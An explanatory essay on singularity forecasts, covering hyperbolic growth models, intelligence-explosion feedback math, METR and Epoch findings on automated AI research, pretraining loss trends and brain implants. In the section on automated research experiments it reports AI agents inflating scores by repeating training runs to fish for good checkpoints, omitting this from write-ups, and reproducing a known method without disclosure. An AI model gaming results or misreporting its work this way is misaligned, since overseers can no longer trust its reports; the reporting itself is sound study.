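In a 2011 article for MIT Technology Review, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the premise about software. They argued that brain science runs into a "complexity brake". The further scientists get into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further, so understanding slows down even as instruments get better. Faster computers would then be available before anyone knew how to write the software for them.

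Kurzweil answered the same month. He said that the instructions for building a brain have to fit in the genome, which after compression holds only about 50 million bytes, roughly half of which concern the brain. The brain has trillions of connections because it repeats a few designs many times over, he argued, so researchers do not have to understand each connection separately. The argument is clever but proves less than he wanted, because short instructions can be very hard to work out from the finished brain, and the genome only works inside a living cell, which does much of the building.

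The argument about brain science mattered less than both men thought. The AI systems that have come closest to Kurzweil's timetable for software are large artificial neural networks trained on huge amounts of text and other data. Engineers built them without scanning brains and with very little new neuroscience. Allen seems to have been right that understanding the brain would be slow, but that has not held AI back in the way he expected.

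Michio Kaku listed several roadblocks to a singularity in his 2011 book *Physics of the Future*. Transistors cannot shrink below the size of atoms. A computer that calculates as fast as a brain is not necessarily intelligent. A robot might be unable to design a robot smarter than itself. Hardware may improve exponentially while software does not, because people have to write the software.

Kaku's point about atoms rests on physics, and the only answer to it is the hope that something will replace the silicon chip. Kurzweil had some evidence on software. In his 2011 reply to Allen, he cited a benchmark planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. People also no longer have to write all the software, so Kaku's picture of a programmer with a pencil is out of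 date. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite a report by OpenAI that its coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every human workday by mid-August 2026. They rightly warn that running time does not measure useful research.

### How a curve can reach infinity

Economists and physicists who use hyperbolic curves don't need to know anything about brains or transistors. They start with a pattern in which the bigger something gets, the faster it grows in percentage terms. If x is the size of the thing, such as the world's output, the simplest equation for this is

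dx/dt = a·x^(1+b)

Here dx/dt is the amount by which x grows per year, a is a constant, and b measures how strongly the percentage growth rate depends on x. Dividing both sides by x gives that rate, g = a·x^b. If b is 0, the growth rate never changes and the curve is exponential. If b is 1, the growth rate doubles every time x doubles. If b is 0.5, x has to quadruple before the growth rate doubles.

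To find when x becomes infinite, collect the x terms on one side and integrate, starting from the present size x0. The result is

x^(−b) = x0^(−b) − a·b·t

The right-hand side falls steadily as time passes. When it gets to zero, x is infinite, and that happens at t = 1/(a·b·x0^b). But a·x0^b is just the present growth rate g, so

time left = 1/(b·g)

The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year. If b is 1, the time left is 1/0.03, or 33 years. Counting from 2026, that gives about 2059, which is close to 2057. If b is 0.5, the time left doubles to 67 years, which gives about 2093.

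| Present growth rate | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2066 | 2106 | Never |
| 3% | 2059 | 2093 | Never |
| 3.5% | 2055 | 2083 | Never |

Changing the growth rate by half a percentage point, which is well below the difference between a good year and a bad one, moves the date by years or decades. The choice of b moves it further. A forecaster can't observe b in one year's figures and has to estimate it from a long stretch of history.

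Historical evidence does not favour b = 1 for the economy. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) finds that from year 1 to 1973 the world's output grew in proportion to the square of its population. For most of that time people produced little beyond what they needed to stay alive, but output per person rose as the population grew. If population follows a hyperbola with b = 1, it is proportional to one divided by the time left. Output is then proportional to one divided by the square of the time left, which is a curve with b = 0.5.

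Fitting the simpler curve to output gives a date that has already passed. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) fits plain hyperbolas to world population and world output over the past two thousand years. The population curve reaches infinity in about 2044 and the output curve in about 1979.

### The curve that ran out on 13 November 2026

The most famous date of this kind has now passed. In November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They calculated that the human population would become infinite on that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years.

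In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food and attract predators. The three authors suggested that people are different because they can communicate, so a larger population cooperates better against nature, more of its members survive, and it grows faster. They tested this on 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and found a value of b very close to 1. The curve differed from the estimates by only about 7% on average. Its growth rate in 1960 was about 1.5% a year, so the formula for the time left gives 67 years.

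Von Foerster and his colleagues were being playful when they gave an exact date. Their fit pointed to late 2026, give or take five and a half years, but they printed 13 November. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist at Rockefeller University, told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that this was von Foerster's birthday. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported when the paper came out that he did not really expect an infinite population. *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (Rocha, 2026) argues that he wanted to show that society would have to regulate its own numbers. The paper does suggest a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, which would keep the average family at just over two children.

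To support its method, the paper also claimed that Charlemagne, with the population figures available to him, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the forecast had to extend only 4% beyond the data, but 4% of two thousand years is most of a human lifetime, which is enough time for people to change how many children they have.

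Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had made no allowance for people deciding to have smaller families. The birth rate has since fallen to roughly half its 1960 level, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, by Shendruk (2026). On the 1960 curve, population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. It should have passed eight billion in about 2004, but didn't until 2022.

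The feedback stopped working long before the population totals showed it. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in the late 1960s and then fell, but the historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the curve stayed fairly accurate until about 1993. Growth in the 1960s had been faster than the curve required, which put the real population ahead of the curve, and the curve took about 25 years to catch up and overtake it. Judged by the totals alone, the forecast would still have looked successful in 1990.

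The data never fixed the date to within five and a half years, either. *End of the world in 2026?*, a web page where readers can adjust the curve, points out that the curve still fits the data reasonably well with a doomsday around 2100 if they change the exponent to match.

### 2052, with oscillations

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who had studied stock market crashes and the way materials break, tried again forty years later. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), they looked at population, world output and several stock market indices, and concluded that all of them pointed to a singularity in 2052, plus or minus ten years, a range that includes 2057.

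They got the date by fitting a hyperbola with a wave added to it, whose swings come faster and faster as the singularity approaches. Sornette and others had found such waves in materials about to fail and in markets about to crash. A simple hyperbola fitted to population, with the date left free, gave 2078. The Dow Jones index of American shares gave 2068 and the S&P index 2067. They judged these dates unreliable because the data fluctuate so much around the simple curve.

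The best fit to population with the wave gave 2056, the closest of these calculations to 2057. The fit to the Dow gave 2053. Johansen and Sornette then refitted the population curve with a few data points added or removed, and got 2052 plus or minus ten years. One refit, which used only data up to 1970, was inconsistent with the rest.

Adding the wave reduced the typical error about fourfold. But it also raised the number of adjustable parameters from four to seven, and the population series had few points. A second solution, also with a wave, gave 2079. Removing the wave or choosing the other solution moves the date by more than twenty years, so it is hard to put much trust in 2056.

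Their curve for the Dow also projected that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, and 100,000 in 2026. The Dow first closed above 40,000 in May 2024, and it began 2026 below 50,000.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since about 1970. They argued that real systems always smooth out a mathematical singularity, as friction does when it stops a coin that is spinning faster and faster on a table. They therefore took the slowdown as a sign that humanity had entered the transition to a new regime. That may be right, but it makes the theory very difficult to refute, because faster growth can be read as a sign that the singularity is approaching and slower growth as a sign that the transition has begun. The new regime might also be nothing like superintelligence, since a world whose population levels off and ages would qualify.

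### 2047, with randomness

The most careful work of this kind is *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), by David Roodman, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). It uses gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. The early figures are educated guesses based on how many people were probably alive and what it took to feed them.

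History is full of shocks such as plagues and wars, so Roodman built randomness into the growth equation. He then ran it 10,000 times from 10,000 BCE and another 10,000 times from 2019. Starting from 2019, the median year in which output becomes infinite is 2047, with a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. In the model, the chance that this never happens is one in 10^69, although Roodman had hoped that adding randomness would remove the infinity or at least make it avoidable.

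Such a tiny probability can't be a sensible estimate for the real world, because the calculation covers random shocks and uncertainty about the numbers in the equation but leaves out the chance that the equation is wrong. The model also fixes dates only loosely over long periods. In runs that start in 10,000 BCE, the median date for the explosion is 1527, and in one run it comes before 3000 BCE.

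Roodman tested the model by fitting it only to the data before a given year and checking how surprising the next figure was. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90% of the simulated futures, so the industrial revolution was a bigger break from past growth than the model predicted. Since 1990, growth has been slower and steadier than the model predicts.

The date depends heavily on how much slower growth is. Roodman's article includes a smooth version of the curve that reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, which implies a b of about 0.56. For output to reach infinity in 2047 with that b, the economy would have to grow by about 6.4% a year in 2019 and 8.5% in 2026. But output doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is about 3.7% a year. If the formula for the time left uses 3.7% growth in 2019 and the same b, the date moves from 2047 to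 about 2067. With 3% growth in 2026, it moves to about 2085.

The curve passes close to the economy's actual size in 2019 but is far too steep there. The date of 2047 holds only if growth soon jumps back to the rate implied by twelve thousand years of history. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, still gives a median of 2047. He contrasts this with what he calls a reasonable inside view, in which population levels off, poorer countries catch up, and world growth settles at 2.5% a year or less.

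Data also support the inside view. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) fits a curve to the growth rate itself, using World Bank figures, and finds it levelling off at about 2.5% a year. If so, b is effectively 0 and there is no singularity date. At that rate, the world economy in 2057 would be a little over twice its size in 2026.

### Why growth stopped speeding up

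Some economics makes the two views easier to reconcile. Suppose an economy has one unit each of workers, machines, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If a generation invests enough to double its workers, machines and skills, output doubles. If it also doubles technology, output quadruples, and the next generation has four times as much to invest. In Roodman's example, output goes from 1 to 4 to 36. Growth keeps accelerating because richer societies can invest more in everything that raises output, including new ideas.

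For most of history, extra food meant that more children survived, and some of those children had ideas about growing food. From the nineteenth century, families in richer countries began to have fewer children, a change known as the demographic transition. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, Tom Davidson (2021), a colleague of Roodman's, notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, although world growth had accelerated greatly over the previous ten thousand. He thinks the demographic transition explains the whole pattern.

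*Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* argues that new ideas get harder to find, so a society needs an exponentially growing population just to sustain steady exponential growth. If more output no longer leads to more people, it is unsurprising that growth has not risen since 1880. If something restores that link, growth can become faster than exponential again.

This explanation is better than saying that all curves eventually bend, because it identifies what would have to change. Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause of an economic explosion. Machines that do the work of researchers would turn output back into more minds much faster than raising children does. The economist William Nordhaus has proposed tests for whether the economy shows signs of this. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the model reaches a 50% chance of growth of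 at least 30% a year by 2043, four years before its median date for infinite output. Growth of 30% would double the world economy in under three years. People living through that would probably call it a singularity, even though output would still be finite.

The formula gives no more certain a date when it is applied to AI research instead of the economy. Li and colleagues study the same equation with x as the quality of AI software, and let improvements arrive at random moments. They find that even when the feedback strength is known exactly, the uncertainty never shrinks relative to the time left. A forecaster who is really about a year from the singularity is proportionally as unsure of the date as one who is a decade away. If the strength is uncertain and might be close to zero, the average waiting time is infinite, because 1/(b·g) grows without limit as b approaches zero. The median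 date can still be finite, which is a good reason for forecasters to report medians.

Nobody expects a real economy or a real machine to reach infinity, so growth has to fall below the curve before the predicted date. Natural resources could limit it. When Roodman added a stock of resources that growth uses up, modeled output exploded and then collapsed. The time it takes ideas to spread could also limit growth. Roodman's equation treats new ideas as spreading around the world instantly, but people take months or years to adopt them.

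Li and colleagues show that if every improvement takes some fixed time to come into use, however short, their curve never reaches infinity. It grows as a double exponential instead, the same kind of growth that Kurzweil assumed for computing. Such a curve can reach enormous values within a few decades, but it has no built-in date, so the forecaster has to choose a threshold.

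## How fast an intelligence explosion could run

In Good's kind of singularity, better AI software does better AI research, which produces still better software. The growth equation from the previous section therefore applies quite directly, although Good's 1965 argument contained no equation or date. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine would be a better designer than the people who built it, so it could build a machine better than itself, and the process would repeat.

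Good's argument that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow shows only that each machine can improve on the last, not how large the improvements would be or how long they would take. *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*, from the think tank the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, notes that Good was thinking more about how the explosion would begin than about its later course.

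Good's reasoning holds whether progress accelerates or slows, so the argument for an explosion also needs the premise that improvements don't get harder faster than the designers get better. Suppose a machine works twice as fast as the engineers who built it, but the next improvement of the same size takes three times as much work. That improvement will take one and a half times as long as the last. If the pattern continues, progress keeps slowing even though every machine is better than the one before. If the next improvement takes only one and a half times as much work, it arrives in three quarters of the time, and progress accelerates.

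### The feedback model

Let S be the quality of AI software, measured by how much computing power it saves. When S doubles, a developer can get the same result with half the computing. Once AI does the research, the simplest model of the loop is

dS/dt = c·S^(1+k)

Here c sets the starting pace, and k is the gain from better AI researchers minus the rising difficulty of new ideas. This is the same equation that gave infinite economic output, with k in place of b, but k can easily be negative. Each doubling takes 2^(−k) times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a time T, then n doublings take

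T × (1 − 2^(−kn)) / (1 − 2^(−k))

If the first doubling takes 12 months and k = +0.5, the second takes 8.5 months, the third takes 6, and the tenth takes about 16 days. All ten take about 40 months, and S becomes infinite a little over a month later. If the first doubling takes 12 months but k = −0.5, the second takes 17 months, the third takes two years, and the tenth takes nearly 23 years. All ten take about 75 years.

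Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. The table shows when the doublings would finish if AI took over the research at the start of 2027, a date chosen only as an example.

| k | Ten doublings take | They finish in |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 40 months | 2030 |
| +0.2 | 5.8 years | 2032 |
| 0 | 10 years | 2037 |
| −0.2 | 20 years | 2047 |
| −0.3 | 30 years | 2057 |
| −0.5 | 75 years | 2101 |

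This model gives 2057 only if k is about −0.3, and a slightly different k moves the date by decades. The dates also depend on how long the first doubling takes, since halving that halves every time in the table. The threshold of a thousandfold improvement is arbitrary, like Kurzweil's billion, because nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence.

### Estimates of the missing number

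Instead of k, researchers usually estimate r, the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. If λ is the gain from better AI researchers and β is the rising difficulty of ideas, then k = λ − β and r = λ/β, so k is positive exactly when r is above 1. With λ set to 1, the 40-month case (k = +0.5) corresponds to an r of 2, and the 75-year case (k = −0.5) to an r of about 0.67.

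Existing estimates are not precise enough to tell these apart. In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson made the case for a fast explosion in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argued from past data that feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Tom Houlden then modeled the explosion in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), with r ranging from 0.4 to 3.6. They estimated a roughly 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in less than one year, and a roughly 20% chance that more than ten years would.

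Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r in two ways for Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI. They first used the number of published papers as a measure of research effort in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates were above 1 in all three fields, but the uncertainty was large enough to include values below 1.

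Their other method used OpenAI's own inputs from 2022 to 2025. Spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year and the number of staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language model software roughly tripled each year. As continuous growth rates, these are 1.3, 0.85 and 1.1. Ho and Whitfill gave computing about two thirds of the weight because it takes about two thirds of the research budget. That gives

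r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

which is about as close to the threshold as an estimate could be.

Ho and Whitfill distrust both results, with good reason. Ideas cross between fields, so a count of papers about language misses some of the effort behind language models. The models' residual connections, for example, owe a lot to computer vision. The data on OpenAI's inputs omit the academic research that its staff use. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly than the companies' effort, so including it would raise r. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average growth rate for software and had to assume that the rate was constant.

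The model may fail during an intelligence explosion, the very situation it is needed for. It comes from economics, where inputs grow by a few percent a year, and it sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. It therefore implies that infinitely many brilliant researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes, but they would actually have to wait for their experiments to finish. The model also treats better AI as if it were more AI, yet Ho and Whitfill point out that infinite copies of GPT-2, an early and weak language model, would do little to change the world.

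### Whether scarce computing power stops the loop

Automation gives a company more researchers but no more of the chips they need to test their ideas, which economists call a bottleneck. If progress depends on labour and computing in the proportions Ho and Whitfill used, and computing stays fixed, better AI increases only labour, which makes up a third of the input. They therefore divided their estimates of r by three, which puts all of them below 1. In the feedback model, with λ = 1 and a first doubling of 12 months, their estimate from OpenAI's inputs then gives k of about −0.7, and ten doublings would take more than two centuries.

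This assumes that the company stops buying chips. Suppose instead that computing keeps growing 3.7-fold a year, and that the number of AI researchers a company can run grows with both its chips and the efficiency of its software. On the same figures, software progress settles at about sixfold a year instead of threefold, and ten doublings take less than four years. If computing doubled only every two years, ten doublings would take about 14 years. So a computing bottleneck could prevent Good's explosion without delaying superhuman AI until 2057, because progress would go about as fast as the supply of chips allowed.

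Some improvements also work better at larger scale, which makes past progress a poor guide to a period when the amount of computing is fixed. Davidson (2026) gives the example of "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of a model at a time, in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* It might save 10% of the computing in a small training run but make a very large run four times as efficient. A company that discovers it and then scales up will credit the whole fourfold gain to research, even though most of the gain depends on the larger scale.

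Davidson thinks this bias is small because companies probably compare their methods every few months, before computing has grown much. In his invented example of the bias, a company uses 10^25 operations to train a model in 2025 and three times as many for the next one in 2026. The old methods would have needed 10^26 operations to match the new model, so the new methods look about 3.3 times as efficient. With the 2025 amount of computing, they might be only 2.5 times as efficient.

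The value of r depends on growth rates, which are logarithms, and the logarithm of 2.5 is about a quarter lower than that of 3.3. The correction would therefore reduce an r of 1.2 to about 0.9. The example uses invented numbers, so it isn't evidence that this bias has occurred, but when r is this close to 1, even a modest bias can decide whether the model predicts an explosion.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic from the inside and found that scores on the company's index of benchmarks had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought that AI had probably caused much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence. Outsiders can't check this very well because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration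 at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

In response, Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divided the feedback loop into three links:

- More capable AI does more research work.
- More research work adds to the total research effort, even without more chips.
- More research effort makes AI more capable.

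He had become much more confident in the first link. On the second, he argued that if extra AI labour has already roughly doubled the pace, computing can't be as strict a bottleneck as some economists think. It could still become one later, which he had always found the most plausible version of the objection. He now expected full automation of AI research sooner than he had before, but was only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow. Even without an explosion, he expected automation to make progress two to three times as fast.

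The doubling might have had another cause, though. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread begun in 2024, a pseudonymous writer pointed out that progress in OpenAI's models sped up similarly that year, when the company introduced reasoning models. These models learn to work through problems by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a grader rewards success. Nobody credited coding agents with that acceleration, because the agents were not good enough. The same kind of training might explain Anthropic's acceleration a year later.

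Davidson's partial answer is that anyone who doubts that AI did the work has to conclude that ordinary research effort produced more progress than expected. That would strengthen his third link. But if reinforcement learning was a single large discovery, it is weak evidence of how hard the next one will be, and k depends on that difficulty.

### Training time and harder ideas

Jeff Hawkins expected superhuman machines but denied that there would be runaway growth. He argued in the IEEE Spectrum report that intelligence comes largely from experience and training, not only from the size of a brain or the quality of its algorithms. Even a brilliantly designed new machine would therefore need long training in each field of expertise, as people do.

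He was right that training is important. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, describes most techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training on a very large body of data. But once a company has trained one model, it can run thousands of copies that start with everything the original learned, whereas human experts have to be trained one at a time.

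Training does set a minimum time for each round. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) mentions outside estimates of three to four months for the largest training runs. In the fast case, the first five doublings already take at least three months each, so a three-month minimum slows only the last five and raises the total from about 40 months to about 49. If every doubling needed a full year of training, ten would take ten years. Hawkins's objection removes the infinity from the model and makes an explosion in days very hard to believe, but it would push the date near 2057 only if each training run took several years.

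It is stronger in fields where experience can't be speeded up. Software can practise programming millions of times a day because a computer can check the results, but a drug's safety over ten years can't be tested that quickly. An explosion confined to AI research could still happen, but the machines it produced might need a long time to become superhuman in medicine.

The philosopher David Thorstad attacked the missing premise in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argued that sustained, accelerating growth in intelligence is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, and that its defenders had offered very little. He gave several reasons to expect the growth to slow. Good ideas become harder to find, one slow part of a process can hold up the rest, and physical limits eventually stop hardware from improving. Exponential increases in computing have also often brought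 only linear improvements in performance, for example in chess.

Thorstad is right that Good's argument does not supply the premise, and Ho and Whitfill's work shows how weak the evidence still is. But ideas can get harder to find without stopping an explosion, since k already allows for rising difficulty. The outcome depends on whether that difficulty rises faster than the researchers' ability.

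One of the best-known examples of this problem actually suggests that it doesn't. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. That is a striking loss of productivity per researcher. But 18-fold growth is only about four doublings of effort, and over four decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled more than twenty times. The resulting r is about 5, far above the threshold. (This doesn't settle the matter for AI software, which is a different field, and chip makers also spent ever larger sums on factories.)

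The point about linear improvement has a similar answer. Suppose a machine's useful ability rises by the same amount every time its software doubles in quality. If k is positive, each doubling takes less time than the last, so ability rises faster and faster. Thorstad's argument is stronger if equal steps in ability produce smaller and smaller gains in research. Then λ falls as the process goes on, and an explosion that starts with k above zero can end before it reaches superintelligence. Physical limits could also end it, but they matter here only if they are close to the human level.

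### Experiments on automated AI research

All of these models begin when AI can do AI research by itself, so the date also depends on how close AI is to that point. Two groups tested this in 2026 using AI agents, which are models that can run programs and carry out long tasks on their own. The groups gave the agents problems that human researchers had already solved but that the agents had not seen.

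*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tested whether Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could invent a better method for post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on text. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time, on the chips that run AI, and no internet access. Epoch compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

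Neither model came close to matching SDPO. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, but it made training much slower. In the same amount of time, the part of the method that followed the rules achieved 15%, and Sol seemed to have copied even that part from earlier methods. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look good. Their records show they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's final write-up did not mention the repeats. If people have to check every result this carefully, progress can go no faster than they can check.

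Epoch also tested two newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without disclosing it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, and Fable 5 didn't either when Epoch gave it the text of the paper. So the models still had difficulty carrying out an idea, as well as thinking of one.

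In the other experiment, the agents chose their own approach to a research question. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model credit, further credit for experiments, and full internet access. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as if for the conference. The researchers call this a shadow evaluation.

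The agents did all the engineering without help, but both papers failed, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had ideas much like the human authors' but dismissed them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed direction after that. They spent less than half of their credit. They asked other AI tools to review their drafts dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research.

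The experiment was small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. But they were confident that the papers were bad, and Kirgis and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the test on one paper's question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

Agents do much better when a computer can score their work. Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran 153 autonomous attempts by 18 models to speed up the training of a small language model, some lasting eight days. Kirgis and colleagues list the company's work on this task among several cases where agents beat a human baseline. Prime Intellect was unsure whether methods found this way would help train large models.

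Machines can therefore already do parts of AI research extremely well, but the parts that still need humans limit the speed-up. If engineering takes 80% of a project's time and AI reduces that to nothing, the project still goes only five times as fast. To start the loop in Good's argument, AI would also have to choose the research questions and notice when an approach has failed.

However, people who work with AI do seem to be getting faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster. METR randomly gave them either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The experiment compared two models, so the benefit over working without AI could be larger. But a script's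 running time is easy to measure, and AI already does best on tasks of this kind.

The experiments by Epoch and by Kirgis and colleagues tested models that were at or near the frontier in mid-2026, and the companies have since released better ones. Owen and Bye thought recent models had done far better than models from a year earlier would have. The failures are good evidence that the loop had still not closed in 2026, but only weak evidence about whether it will close by 2030.

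### The sudden fall in pretraining loss

If AI is speeding up AI research, the effect should eventually appear in the quality of new models. The best public data on this cover pretraining, the first stage of training, when a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Developers measure its errors as "loss", or log-perplexity, which would be zero for a model that predicted every piece correctly and with complete certainty.

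Pachocki published these scores for OpenAI's models on 22 November 2026. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, while newer models scored below 0.8. With natural logarithms, a score of 0.99 means the model was about as uncertain as if it had 2.7 equally likely options, and a score of 0.8 corresponds to 2.2 options. A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, despite the seemingly small change in score. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between about 0.70 and 0.68.

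Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's data for METR on 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Loss would have taken nearly seven years to fall from GPT-4's level to 0.76 at the earlier rate, but would take about one year at the later rate. Another five or six months at the later rate would bring it into the range Pachocki described.

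Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining, like the one in mathematics, could conceivably come as soon as 2027. That would be close to Good's explosion if AI made most of the discoveries. But the acceleration in the data is not evidence of whether people or AI made the discoveries so far, and gw's post contains an ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company could then use computing power it had not been able to use well before.

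Other data fit this explanation. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. If progress had stalled, the slow period was unusually slow, and comparing it with the catch-up period exaggerates the speedup. From late 2022 to late 2026, loss fell by an average of roughly 0.05 a year, about twice the earlier rate and a third of the later one.

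Some also doubt the measurement. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text into pieces, and the published scores may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI accepts that its test data are limited. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase doubts that an artefact explains the shape, and the 2024 change in splitting text would not easily produce such a large fall in newer models.

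Pretraining loss also misses a large part of AI progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with the later reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. So AI kept improving during the flat part of the curve, and the steep part does not mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast.

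Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which uses the company's own data to show that loss has also fallen over time at Anthropic, but he warns that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning. He wants companies to avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, so he evidently thinks such self-improvement is possible in practice.

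Another year of scores could help separate the explanations. If OpenAI was mostly catching up, its loss should fall more slowly once it has used up the two years of delayed research. If AI is doing a growing share of the work and k is above zero, the loss should keep falling at its new pace or faster, even in months when the company adds few chips.

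## How far technology has merged with human bodies

Kurzweil's singularity requires connecting AI to human brains, however fast the software improves. The device would have to read signals from much of the brain and write signals back, well enough that a person could think with a machine as easily as with their own memory. Healthy people would also have to want one, because connecting a few thousand patients would not merge humanity with its machines.

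In a 2014 TED talk, Kurzweil said that in twenty years, robots the size of blood cells would link the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain that does most deliberate thinking, to an artificial neocortex in the cloud. His 2024 book still predicts this for the 2030s. Nobody has built such a robot, but some people have a brain-computer interface, a device that connects the brain to a machine by reading signals from the brain or sending signals to it.

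### From electrode to word

The fullest public record of what an implant can do comes from one participant in a trial run partly at the University of California, Davis. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, describe nearly two years of use by a man with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. He can move his eyes and, to a limited extent, his neck, but few people can understand his speech. The system turns his attempts to speak into text in six steps:

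1. He tries to say a sentence. Neurons in the part of the cortex that controls the speech muscles fire, though the muscles respond poorly. Each firing produces a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second.
2. Four silicon arrays, each with 64 electrodes 1.5 millimetres long, pick up the voltage near those neurons. Wires carry the signal out through his scalp, and the equipment samples every electrode 30,000 times a second.
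3. A computer filters out slower electrical activity and counts spikes, which show up as dips below a threshold. It also measures how strong the signal is at the frequencies typical of spikes. Two measurements from each of 256 electrodes make 512 numbers every 20 milliseconds.
4. A neural network converts these numbers into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds of American English, about twelve times a second.
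5. Language models combine the probabilities with statistics about which words tend to follow which, and find the likeliest sentence from a vocabulary of 125,000 words.
6. The words appear on a screen, and a synthetic voice that resembles his own before the illness can read them out.

The equipment takes about 7.7 million voltage samples a second and produces roughly one word a second. It detects attempted movements of the mouth and throat, so it reveals his memories or opinions only if he tries to put them into words.

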